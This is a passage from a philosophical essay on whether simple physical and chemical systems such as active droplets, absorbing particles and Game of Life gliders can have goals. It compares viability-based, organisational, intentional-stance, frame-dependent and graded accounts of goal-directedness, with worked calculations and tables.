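To break the link between a drop's movement and the location of its source, we record the paths of many drops, then use a fine needle to carry each new drop along a randomly chosen path from another dish. Its speed and chemistry stay the same, but its direction no longer depends on where its own source is. Handling might damage the drops, so we should also carry a comparison group along paths recorded in dishes with the source on the same side as their own.

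After ten minutes, every perishable drop in the comparison group is intact, but only a quarter of the scrambled ones are, because the others went to the wrong edge. If we measure viability as the chance of still being intact, scrambling lowers the perishable drop's viability by 0.75 and the durable drop's by zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's entropy measure also gives zero for the durable drop, which is equally likely to be at any of the four edges in both groups.

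The choice of time matters too. If we had stopped after one minute, the loss would have been zero for both kinds.

The absorbing particle as we have defined it is durable, since it lives in water rich enough to feed its whole surface. Could uneven growth save a perishable drop? Suppose the drop has radius R₀ and starts a distance x₀ down the gradient from the point where c_0 equals c_s. Below that point it shrinks as it climbs. Dividing its rate of shrinking by its drift speed gives its radius R when it is still a distance x from safety:

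R² = R₀² − (x₀² − x²)/3.

The drop reaches safety only if its starting distance from it, x₀, is less than √3 R₀, about 1.7 times its starting radius. A drop that starts farther away dissolves on the way, however steep the gradient is, because a steeper gradient speeds up the climb and the shrinking equally. So a drop that moves by uneven growth can have something at stake in its climb only if it starts close to safety.

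The table compares the two drops with a thermostat and a bacterium.

| System | Separable signal | Survives less well if scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Durable drop | No | No |
| Perishable drop | No | Yes |
| Room thermostat | Yes | No |
| *E. coli* among scattered food | Yes | Yes |

Control and stakes are therefore independent. The perishable drop is a problem for the view that stakes are enough, because it moves by the same mechanism as the durable drop. A ball of ice that rolls into a cold hollow is a harder case. It would have melted anywhere else on the slope, so scrambling its direction shortens its existence, yet it only rolls downhill, like a marble in a bowl. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can accept this result, because they intend their measure for any physical system. But it means that a positive score doesn't solve the equilibrium problem.

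What the ice and the perishable drop stand to lose does not help explain how they move. The ice would have rolled into the hollow even if the hollow had been hot, and the drop would have climbed towards a source that destroyed it. Bacteria also swim towards things that do them no good, but their receptors and motors exist only because earlier swimming kept the cell, or its ancestors, fed.

### Who decides what counts as surviving?

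Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. This is awkward because they want to avoid theories that make information meaningful only relative to a goal assigned by an observer. They reply that a viability function, unlike most such goals, applies to any physical system, and that almost any other goal requires the system to keep existing. Sowinski and colleagues call their measure endogenous, meaning it comes from the system itself. In their model, though, the programmers set the rule that the forager is dead when its tank is empty.

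Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest that a system's own dynamics might determine its viability function. In the protocell, for example, the rates of production and breakdown set the tipping point at 0.5, and an observer who put it at 1 instead would make false predictions about which protocells recover.

A glider in the Game of Life is an even simpler case. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which every cell is either live or dead. A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. In one of its phases it looks like this, with O for a live cell:

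```
. O .
. . O
O O O
```

If we make the middle cell live as well, the whole pattern disappears in four steps. A lone live cell three or more squares away from the glider dies at the next step without affecting the glider. The rule alone determines which of these disturbances the glider survives.

We still have to decide that the glider is the thing whose survival counts, because the rule is stated only in terms of cells. The same choice arose with the Lenia creatures that Cool and colleagues studied in 2026, which regained their shape after a disturbance but not their direction of travel. Whether they survived depends on whether direction counts as well as shape. Intrinsic viability therefore answers part of the complaint. Once we have said what the system is, we can work out from its dynamics what would destroy it. The glider also shows that a system can have limits without responding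 to them, since nothing in the glider detects when it is close to one.

Researchers who build synthetic cells, assemblies of molecules that imitate some functions of living cells, have used the scrambling test in both ways. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* notes that Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition already covers non-living synthetic cells if they operate out of equilibrium. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* recommends replacing survival with success at a set task, such as making a toxin that kills cancer cells in response to a chemical signal. That is a sensible way to evaluate a medical device, but the engineer sets the synthetic cell's task, as with a thermostat.

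### Does the organisational account let in too much?

García-Valdecasas makes two charges. The first is that autopoiesis, or self-production, isn't enough for a goal. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The three form an autocatalytic set, which produces and regenerates itself much as an autopoietic system does. Maturana and Varela didn't count such sets as autopoietic because they don't make their own boundary. García-Valdecasas thinks this is somewhat arbitrary, since Varela also said that the process matters more than the materials. He argues that the set still has no goal, because nothing benefits when it makes more of A.

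This charge doesn't automatically apply to Mossio and Bich, who never rely on a physical boundary. They count catalysts as constraints, so an autocatalytic set that replaced all its own catalysts would come close to closure. They know of no clear example of closure outside biology except in theoretical and computer models, and they say that a real chemical network with closure would be "at the edge" of the biological domain. They would accept that such a network had a goal. This is consistent, but a critic could object that they call the network nearly alive only because it meets their condition.

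The second charge is that Mossio and Bich's account doesn't identify a beneficiary. García-Valdecasas argues that constraints can support one another without doing so for the sake of anything. He also warns against confusing a necessary condition with a purpose, since a heart is necessary for heart attacks but its purpose isn't to cause them.

Mossio and Bich can answer the point about heart attacks, because a heart attack doesn't help maintain the heart. The objection that there is no beneficiary is harder to answer, but they could say that the beneficiary is the organisation that persists while its molecules come and go. García-Valdecasas calls an autocatalytic set a mere abstraction because each new molecule of A is a different molecule from the last. But an organism replaces its molecules too, and he doesn't think that makes it an abstraction.

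His own answer is that the constraints need a further constraint to hold them together, which he illustrates with Deacon's hypothetical autogen. In an autogen, an autocatalytic set also makes molecules that assemble into a shell. The shell closes around the catalysts and stops the reaction before it uses up its materials. If the shell breaks where there is more material, the reaction starts again and builds a new shell. In García-Valdecasas's view, the intact whole is the beneficiary, because catalysis and shell assembly keep each other from running to exhaustion. I doubt this identifies a beneficiary in any sense that closure doesn't. Both accounts describe a whole that persists because its parts maintain it, and García-Valdecasas adds that this persistence is good for the whole.

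Babcock objects that Mossio and Bich fail to exclude goals from inanimate nature. The hard cases for their account are candle flames, hurricanes and other patterns that form by themselves in a flow of energy. A flame melts its own wax and draws in fresh air, so it seems to help maintain itself. Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about whether such patterns really constrain themselves or merely follow from their surroundings. If they do constrain themselves, Mossio and Bich accept that these patterns have goals of a minimal kind, with a single constraint instead of a network. Babcock takes this concession as support for his view that goal-directedness extends well beyond living things.

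The concession is less damaging than Babcock suggests. Mossio and Bich wanted to explain what makes organisms distinctive, and they can still do that if closure separates a cell from a hurricane. But the concession does damage the simpler claim that only living things have goals of their own. Babcock also complains that Mossio and Bich never give an example that makes the two levels of a closed system clear. This is a little harsh, since they discuss enzymes, which act on a cell's reactions and are also produced by its metabolism.

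Babcock also repeats the philosopher Justin Garson's objection that an organisational account seems to imply that a panic disorder has a function, because the disorder helps to maintain itself. The reply from closure is that the disorder isn't part of the network, because it depends on the body but the body's other constraints don't depend on it. This reply works less well for a harmful trait that the body has come to rely on.

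### Could a real droplet have something to lose?

The John Templeton Foundation describes a research project on whether some non-living systems show minimal forms of goal-directed behaviour. The researchers use this term to mean responding to conditions in ways that help achieve intrinsic goals such as persistence and growth. They plan to develop a formal theory and test it on an active droplet in the laboratory and on computer models of chemical networks that sustain or assemble themselves. They argue that such behaviour may have been as important to the origin of life as self-replication or metabolism, because a system that can reach sources of free energy is more likely to last.

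On that definition, a droplet that finds the salt must also last longer or grow more because it found it. The droplet experiments described earlier mostly measured where droplets went and how fast, so they don't show whether this happens. Hanczyc's fuelled droplet is a promising candidate, because it moves away from its own waste into fresh solution, where its reaction may continue for longer. An experimenter could carry some of these droplets along paths recorded from others and compare how long the reactions last in the two groups.

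Even a clear difference would need interpreting, because the oil is still there when the fuel runs out and the droplet stops. Scandola and colleagues describe the end of movement as death, and on that view the droplet would have prolonged its life by moving. But if the droplet is just the body of oil, it has lost nothing by stopping.

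## Is the goal in the system or in our description of it?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that whether a thing has a goal depends on how we describe it, although some descriptions work much better than others. When we take what he called the intentional stance, we assume that a thing has beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) is about systems whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict this way. When we take the physical stance, we instead predict behaviour from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. On Dennett's view, a thing has goals if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does and captures a pattern that simpler descriptions leave out.

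Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Whether someone has a belief could be like whether they have a virus, which is a fact about what is inside them even if nobody discovers it, or like whether they have style or talent, which is more open to interpretation. Dennett wants to keep something of each view. He imagines a Martian who predicts human behaviour from physics alone. A human overhears a telephone call and predicts that a car will soon arrive with someone carrying a bottle of wine. The Martian could predict this only through an enormous calculation, so the human's success looks miraculous. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that some patterns in human affairs impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". For example, if one road is closed, the driver takes another and still brings the wine.

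### What does the stance add for a thermostat or a drop?

Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain that it is a borderline case because we can describe it mechanically ("start heating if the room is too cold") or by its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature"), and neither description is much simpler than the other. A falling stone is easier to classify, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not.

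In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter condition, that no single mechanism explains all the behaviour attributed to the goal. An animal meets this condition because it seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism explains every occasion on which it closes the switch.

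The absorbing particle fails this test too, since the formula for its drift covers everything it does. Describing the particle as seeking the source can still let us predict where it will end up in a maze without calculating the gradient in every channel. But we can also predict that a marble will end up at the bottom of an oddly shaped bowl without calculating its path. The goal description also gives the wrong prediction if the particle starts on the slope of a small concentration peak with a higher one farther off, because the particle will stay at the small peak. We could redefine the goal as climbing whatever slope the particle is on, but that only restates the mechanism.

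### Scoring two descriptions of the same path

Orseau and his co-authors turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. If we start with no preference between the two, the probability that a system is an agent, given its observed path, is

P(agent | path) = M_g/(M_d + M_g),

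where M_g is the probability that the goal-based descriptions give to the path and M_d is the probability that the mechanical ones give it. Each is an average over many descriptions. The agent can make mistakes, so a detour counts against a goal without ruling it out.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. Described as an agent, it knows the map and heads for one of the balloons. Each score in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a description gave to the triangle's path, so a lower score means a better fit.

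| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path is about 940 times more probable under the agent description, and even the wasteful detour favours the agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. These margins depend heavily on which descriptions Orseau and colleagues allowed. The agent's score for the path with two targets comes from a model that lets the agent switch targets. Without that option, its score is 92.1 and the triangle is classified as a device. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the method never tested whether the wall-follower was trying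 to avoid walls. Neither description fits the random path well, but the formula has no third option, so the path comes out as 92 per cent likely to be a device.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. Suppose each balloon gave off a scent and the device description included scent as an input. The rule "move towards the stronger scent" would also predict a straight path to a balloon, so the agent description would lose much of its advantage. Similarly, a droplet in a maze can look like an agent if an observer sees only the walls, but like a device once the observer can also measure the acidity.

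Orseau and his co-authors also consider how to weigh simple descriptions against complicated ones. If we penalize only length, any agent can also be described as a device, because adding a planning program to the device description lengthens it by only a fixed amount. If we penalize computing time as well, the agent description has an unfair advantage because its planning time isn't counted, and almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty for goals. They call the resulting probability subjective, and it is hard to see how any neutral rule could set these penalties.

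### Swapping the attractant

Changing a particle's surroundings can distinguish between two descriptions that fit the same path. If a particle becomes tougher when it absorbs solute A, an observer might conclude that it climbs the gradient in order to become tougher. The rival, mechanical description is that it moves towards the side where it absorbs more of the solute.

A particle with a radius of 10 micrometres, placed in the gradient from the earlier worked example, drifts 2.4 micrometres uphill in 80 seconds, while jostling typically moves it about 2 micrometres either way. It therefore ends up higher than it started in about nine trials out of ten. The observer's goal description can match this rate by allowing for a mistake one time in ten. If the particle goes up in nine trials and down in one, the goal description and the description in terms of drift and jostling both give that sequence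 a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, so the odds between them stay even.

If we replace A with solute B, which diffuses at the same rate and has the same affinity for the particle's surface but doesn't toughen it, climbing no longer serves the supposed goal. The goal description then makes up and down equally likely. The mechanical description predicts no change, because every quantity in the drift formula is the same as before. If the particle again goes up nine times and down once, the goal description gives that sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If we began with no preference between the two descriptions, the odds are now 40 to 1 in favour of the mechanical one, a probability of 97.5 per cent.

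The observer could reply that the particle's goal is to take up as much of anything as it can, which fits all 20 trials. The swap therefore rules out only one goal. But the new goal was chosen to match the mechanism, and it adds no predictions to those we can already make from the mechanism.

Adler's fucose, which attracts *E. coli* without feeding it, amounts to the same swap for a bacterium, and by the same arithmetic, it would count against the idea that the cell seeks food. *Azospirillum*, which follows only what it can metabolise, would pass this test. But the intentional stance allows for false beliefs, so we can still say that *E. coli* wants food and mistakes fucose for galactose. The test is therefore not enough to conclude that one bacterium seeks food and the other doesn't.

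We could also say that the particle mistakes B for A, but attributing a mistake adds testable predictions only for the bacterium. If a bacterium detects food in one way and uses it in another, some cells should be able to use a food without approaching it, as Adler's mutants did. The particle's uptake and movement can't be separated in this way.

### Does the answer depend on the observer's frame?

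Two papers from 2025 make a stronger claim than Dennett's. Both are about artificial agents, but their arguments are general. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can say whether a system is an agent only relative to a frame, meaning a set of prior choices about what to count. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each requires such a choice.

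An agent must have a boundary, but we can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick to include the stick or leave it out. It must be the source of its own action, but what counts as the source depends on which causes we include. It must have a goal, but we can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Finally, it must adapt, but if a thing always responds in the same way to the same input, we can say either that it adapts whenever the input changes or that it follows one fixed rule and never adapts. Both descriptions fit the absorbing particle.

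Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a philosophical argument and not a formal proof. They are persuasive about the need for choices, but less so when they call those choices arbitrary. A ship has one speed relative to the water and another relative to the seabed. Once we specify which we mean, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Some facts also stay the same in every frame. However we define a goal, the particle still climbs after we swap A for B. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, but mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle.

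Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because it shows only how well a model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with cheese, and the proposed measure is how well we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it is trying to reach the cheese. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish seeking from wandering.

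Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today, or only to stop being hungry, and the same path can fit all of these. The observer who gave the particle a new goal after the swap exploited the same uncertainty. We can narrow the choice by offering the mouse a different cheese or by feeding it first. They are right that we can always divide the remaining goals more finely, but the mouse can still have a goal, just as a table has a length even though we can't measure it to infinitely many decimal places.

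Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small artificial neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the settings held no information about the task, since anyone could have told the networks apart by running them. A governor and a thermostat also have few parts in common, yet an engineer can find the signal in each and disconnect it. Rajcic and Søgaard do allow that measurement may be useful where its assumptions hold.

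### Where does the agent end?

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) treats drawing the system's boundary as the most important choice. A system that reaches a goal starts in any of many states and ends in one of a few, so its entropy, or the spread of its possible states, falls. Conversely, Samengo argues that we can ascribe a goal to anything whose entropy falls.

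The absorbing particle meets this condition near a maintained peak. If it may start anywhere within a centimetre of the peak on either side, and after a few weeks is usually within a tenth of a millimetre, the range of its possible positions has shrunk a hundredfold, a loss of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the information about where it started is preserved in the movements of the water and solute. If we count the particle, the dish and the source as one system and track every molecule, no information has been lost and, by Samengo's criterion, there is no goal.

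Her own example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that works a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules through to the left but not to the right, until the right chamber is empty. An observer who leaves out the demon can say that the gas wants to shrink. But the demon remembers where each molecule came from, and if the observer includes the demon's memory, the total entropy stays the same.

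This is a good argument that one process can look goal-directed or not depending on where we draw the boundary. But once we have chosen a boundary, whether the entropy inside it falls is a fact, so it doesn't follow that the observer creates the goal. Samengo partly accepts this and says that the observer and the world both contribute. A bigger problem is that her criterion includes too much. It would give Mayr's hot iron a goal, because iron bars heated to many different temperatures all cool to room temperature, and their entropy falls as they do.

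Samengo replies that observers assign a goal to a qualifying system only when the real source of order is hidden or would take too much effort to describe, and when the simpler description still predicts well. If the demon stopped working from time to time, "the gas wants to shrink" would start to give wrong predictions. On this account, we don't assign the iron a goal because we understand cooling well enough not to need one. But this makes the iron's goal depend on how much physics we know, which was also the problem with Nagel's remark about the pendulum before Newton.

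Treating the lineage as the system, rather than the single cell, may help with the bacterium that swims towards fucose. If fucose permanently replaced galactose, cells that wasted energy swimming towards it would presumably leave fewer descendants, and after many generations the population might ignore it. The goal of finding food would then predict what happens to the lineage better than it predicts what any one cell does. A population of absorbing particles would never change in this way, because they don't reproduce.

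### Would there be goals without anyone to notice them?

Bedau argues that goals can't depend on human interest, for three reasons. If they did, nothing could have had a goal before there were humans. People also take no interest in most of the goals that organisms have, and some forms of life may never be discovered. Finally, caring a great deal about whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal, so human interest isn't enough.

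These objections work well against the claim that somebody must actually take an interest. Dennett can avoid the first two by saying that a system has a goal if an observer would predict it better by assuming it had one, whether or not any observer exists. An undiscovered bacterium would qualify, just as an undiscovered mineral can be soluble. He can also answer the third, because caring about a marble doesn't make its movements easier to predict.

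Samengo writes that purposeful agents "do not exist per se" and that observers construct them mentally. Her view faces two problems. It seems to mean that there were no goals before there were observers. It also leads to a regress, because she says that observing goals is itself goal-directed behaviour, so the observer's goal would exist only in some observer's description, and so would that observer's. Samengo suggests that the same brain can be both observer and observed when a person thinks about their own purposes, but she admits that she can't give a finished account of this. A theory that ties goals only to possible observers doesn't need such an account.

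### Goals for the system itself

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, looks for goals in a system's causes and effects instead of its behaviour. She describes simulated organisms, called animats, that had to move left or right to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Each had a network of two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between, all of them either on or off. The researchers let 50 populations evolve for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake.

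Albantakis compares two of these perfect animats. In the first, signals pass only from the sensors towards the motors. In the second, two of the inner elements also affect each other. An observer can describe both as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but only the second contains what she calls a causally autonomous entity, a set of parts that constrain one another rather than just a series of switches. Her measure, Φ, comes from integrated information theory, a much-disputed theory of consciousness. Roughly, Φ is the information about the system's own past and future that is lost when we cut the system in the least damaging place. It is zero for the first network.

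This replies directly to Samengo, because the boundary falls around the set of elements with the highest Φ, not wherever an observer chooses to put it. Albantakis says the animats are still a long way from having goals of their own, so integration is at most one requirement. Integration brought no clear advantage on the simple task, since only 6 of the 13 perfect strains had feedback connections, but more integrated networks did evolve when the task was harder.

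By her standard, Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle has no goal of its own, because its wires run only from the sensors to the motors and the loop that corrects its heading passes through the room. *E. coli* comes closer to meeting the standard because receptor activity and methylation affect each other inside the cell. The absorbing particle is hard to classify because it isn't divided into elements that switch on and off. Its two sides do influence each other, since each takes up solute that might otherwise have reached the other. If that were enough for a positive Φ, much ordinary matter would have one too. The measure also doesn't explain why a loop inside the system should matter more to having a goal than a loop through its surroundings that performs the same function.

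### When is it useful to speak of a goal?

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) distinguish whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether mentioning a goal helps explain what happens. These debates often treat the two questions as one.

Their test for candidates is to imagine isolating a thing and putting it down somewhere else in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going and reproduce without being fitted into a particular place, it is a candidate. Most free-living cells and whole organisms pass, and so do honeybee colonies, which beekeepers routinely move. A human gene fails because the cell copies it only if it sits in the right kind of position in a larger stretch of DNA. Hearts and most other organs fail too. Stretches of DNA called retrotransposons can copy themselves to new places in the genome,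 but certain kinds can do so only if others supply the necessary proteins, so those kinds count as candidates in some cells but not in others.

Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of normal environment is somewhat arbitrary, so their test needs a frame as well. They also decline to say whether any candidate really has a goal. They think a mechanical account could in principle explain everything a candidate does.

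A thing can fail the first test and still be worth describing in terms of goals. The table gives examples of all four combinations.

| | Explained step by step | Explained by a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | How a bacterium regulates its genes | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |
| Not a candidate | A standard biochemical pathway | A gene aims to make copies of itself |

A full mechanical explanation of the heart would fill a book, but it is often enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood. Describing a thing by its purpose also suggests hypotheses to test, but it can mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

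Bourrat and Barron deliberately limit their account to biology. If we applied it to the absorbing particle, the particle wouldn't be a candidate for goal-seeking. It would last if we moved it elsewhere in the dish, but so would a pebble, and neither does anything to maintain its organisation or to reproduce. A chemist might still find it convenient to say that the particle seeks the source, and might think of moving the source to see if the particle follows. But the same phrase would mislead a chemist who expected the particle to stop climbing once solute B replaced solute A.

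## Can goal-seeking come in degrees?

A chemist who says that the absorbing particle seeks the source may mean that it does so only to a small degree. Most of the theories considered so far treat goal-seeking as all or nothing. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock think it comes in degrees and that many non-living things have some.

### Guidance from outside

In McShea and Babcock's theory, a goal-seeking thing moves inside a larger structure, called a field, that directs it. The field for a homing torpedo is the sound spreading from the ship, and for a bacterium it is the chemical gradient. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) adds the example of the dung beetle, which uses the Milky Way to keep its bearing as it rolls its ball in a straight line away from the dung heap. Because the field extends over the whole region in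 which the thing moves, it can redirect the thing wherever it strays, which produces persistence, and guide it from wherever it starts, which produces plasticity.

In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) argue that every goal-seeking thing is directed from outside, as a hammer is shaped by its maker, with physical fields taking the place of the maker's intentions. They reject Aristotle's view that artefacts get their ends from outside but natural things have ends because of an inner nature, arguing that inner natures are mysterious.

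Babcock's rule of thumb is that the more a thing can stray from its path towards an end and then return, the more goal-directed it is. A falling rock hardly strays, so it scores almost nothing. A marble may circle its bowl for a few seconds before it settles, so it ranks above the rock but is still barely goal-directed. A bacterium strays all the time and recovers, so it ranks far above both. A thrown ball doesn't qualify at all, because it doesn't return to its old course after a gust deflects it. McShea also excludes a helium atom in a balloon, although the atom follows the balloon, on average, when someone moves it. He thinks goal-seeking requires a balance between direction from the field and freedom to wander.

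The absorbing particle near a maintained peak should rank a little above the marble, because jostling keeps pushing it away and it keeps drifting back. But the rule is hard to apply, because we could measure straying in two ways, and neither seems to capture a difference in goal-seeking. If we count how far a thing actually strays, a particle with a radius of 1 micrometre outranks one of 10 micrometres, because the smaller one wanders about three times as far from the peak and drifts back at the same rate. If we count how far a thing could stray and still return, the ranking depends on the width of the peak, and a marble in a wide bowl outranks the same marble in a narrow one.

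McShea and Babcock's second measure is the number of levels at which one structure directs another inside it. The marble is a solid object in a gravitational field, with no further levels inside. The bacterium has a few levels, since the gradient affects structures that direct others within the cell. The beetle has more levels, and several such systems side by side for tasks like avoiding obstacles and regulating its body. By this standard the particle belongs with the marble, because no part of it directs another.

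This seems a better way to rank them, but it relies on what is inside the bacterium, since the gradient surrounds the particle too. In *E. coli* the inner level is presumably the CheY that spreads through the cell and directs the motors, which is the separable signal that made the bacterium a controller. McShea and Babcock can reply that CheY is external to the motors, since they use "external" relative to a level. That keeps the theory consistent, but they would also be conceding that the ranking depends largely on how the cell is organised.

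### A law that predicts microbes

Nagel and Mayr excluded the marble because its return follows directly from the laws of nature. Babcock replies that if we had a law that predicted how microbes seek food, they would be less mysterious but still goal-seeking. If so, the fact that the marble follows Newton's laws doesn't rule out its having a goal either, and it seems to lack one only because we understand it so well.

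The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a goal-seeking thing must be unpredictable, perhaps because seeking seems to require an open outcome. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, answer that a thing can be free relative to a field even if physical laws fix its every movement. Atoms in a drifting balloon can move anywhere inside it, although each collision follows a law. Lions often fail to catch gazelles, and they would still fail if physical laws fixed the result of every hunt in advance. Likewise, the imagined law would predict which microbes starve.

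Nagel and Mayr can accept all this, because they exclude the marble for lacking a programme, or suitably independent parts, that helps bring it back, not for being predictable. The law of microbes would hold only for cells with the right internal organisation. Mutants without CheY wouldn't follow it, even in the same gradient. Mayr could therefore say that the law describes what the programme does and holds because of it.

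However, the marble's return also depends on more than natural law, because the bowl must be unbroken. Those who exclude the marble therefore have to explain which arrangements of parts count. The absorbing particle already has its own law, the formula for its drift. It differs from the bacterium in that its law depends on the properties of its material and the solution, with no connection between parts that we could cut. Babcock's thought experiment doesn't show whether that difference matters.

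### Can we measure it?

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose separate measures of persistence and plasticity. They define persistence as how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is how much the length of its path increases with its starting distance, compared with something that goes straight to the goal. They don't rely on arrival alone, because in one or two dimensions even a random walker eventually reaches any given point, unless something blocks or repels it. They demonstrate the measures on bacteria climbing a gradient and a person following a gradient of heat, and conclude that the two seem partly independent.

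The absorbing particle is an idealisation, so no tracks of it have been recorded, but we can estimate its scores from the earlier formulas. Suppose a particle with a radius of 10 micrometres is one centimetre from a maintained peak, where the gradient is as steep as in the worked example. It would end up nearer the peak half the time by chance alone. The table counts only movement along the line to the peak.

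| Time between observations | How often the particle is nearer the peak | Distance moved for each micrometre gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | About 55% | About 6 micrometres |
| 80 seconds | About 90% | About 1.1 micrometres |
| 10 minutes | Over 99.9% | 1 micrometre |

The particle's scores for persistence and plasticity depend heavily on how often we observe it, because jostling dominates its motion over short intervals and drift dominates over long ones. Over ten minutes, both scores are almost perfect.

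*E. coli* does worse. In the gentle gradient that Barkai and Leibler considered, it swims about 20 micrometres for each micrometre it moves up the gradient. If we treat its swimming as a random walk with one-second steps and a slight uphill drift, it is nearer its goal in about 70 per cent of trials after 80 seconds and about 93 per cent after ten minutes. A steeper gradient would improve these figures, but tumbling would still make its path longer than a straight line. Neither measure includes speed, so the particle scores no lower for taking days over a journey that the bacterium would finish in about three hours.

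A falling rock would score highest on Lee and McShea's measures, since it always moves towards the ground and takes the shortest path. It ranks almost lowest under Babcock's rule for the same reason. Lee and McShea can defend their measures because they designed them for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they deny that any score can show whether a system is goal-directed. The measures are therefore useful for comparing two strains of bacteria. We can also use them to measure precisely how well the particle approaches the peak, but we need some other reason to say that it is seeking the peak.

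### How far a model reaches in time

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, rank systems by how far their models extend into the past and future. They start from the free energy principle, which describes a system as if it had a model m of how hidden states of the world, s, produce its observations, o. The system tends to lower a quantity called variational free energy:

F = −log P(o|m) + KL[Q(s) || P(s|o, m)].

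The first term is large when the observation is improbable under the model. The second measures how far Q, the system's estimate of the hidden states, is from the best estimate possible with that model. A system can lower F by improving its estimate or by acting so that it observes what the model predicts.

According to Beni and Friston, even a cup of tea cooling in a cold room is goal-directed in a basic sense, because it keeps approaching the temperature of the room. But its rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature. A person who adds cold milk to her tea because she expects that it would otherwise burn her tongue is at the other end of the scale. Her behaviour depends on what she expects to follow from actions she hasn't yet taken. Beni and Friston group natural selection with the tea, because selection adapts organisms to their surroundings without anticipating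 the results.

The absorbing particle clearly belongs with the tea. Its distance from the peak follows the same equation as the temperature difference between the tea and the room, if that difference shrinks in proportion to its size. *E. coli* is slightly closer to goal-seeking because its methyl groups hold a record of the past few seconds, but nothing known about its signalling suggests that it compares what would happen if it did or didn't tumble. Beni and Friston themselves say that a single cell may lack the more advanced kind of goal-directedness.

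They also describe the difference mathematically. In a Markovian process, the future depends on the present state and not on how the system got there. This test is less reliable because the methyl groups are part of the bacterium's present state, and once we include them, its next tumble may depend only on the present too. The ability to anticipate the results of different actions is a clearer criterion, but it identifies planning, which is more than most people mean when they say a bacterium seeks food. The scale is therefore of little use for distinguishing the bacterium from the particle.

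### Does it help to look for a goal?

In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), the biologist Michael Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik place systems on a scale by experiment. They say that a system has a goal whenever methods built around goals, such as control theory and behavioural science, help us to predict and control it. Using these methods should also lead to discoveries, but these may take decades to accumulate, so Levin and Resnik also suggest a quicker sign, which is how much a small intervention achieves. In one of their examples, a 24-hour stimulus led to a vertebrate leg regrowing over a year and a half. The experimenters didn't have to direct each cell, so the tissue must have organised much of the growth itself.

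On this view, a thermostat has a goal, unlike granite. Levin and Resnik require at least persistence and plasticity, and say that neither complexity nor lifelike movement is enough. We can find out what a system can do only by disturbing it in experiments.

Describing droplets as goal-seeking is somewhat useful. An engineer who wants a droplet to cross a maze can put acid at the exit, as Lagzi and colleagues did, instead of steering the droplet at each junction. But a funnel saves the same effort with a marble. The idea that the absorbing particle seeks the richest spot also suggests experiments, such as moving the source or adding a second peak. The drift formula already predicts the results, though, and is more accurate than the goal description when there are two peaks, so the goal description can help us discover little else.

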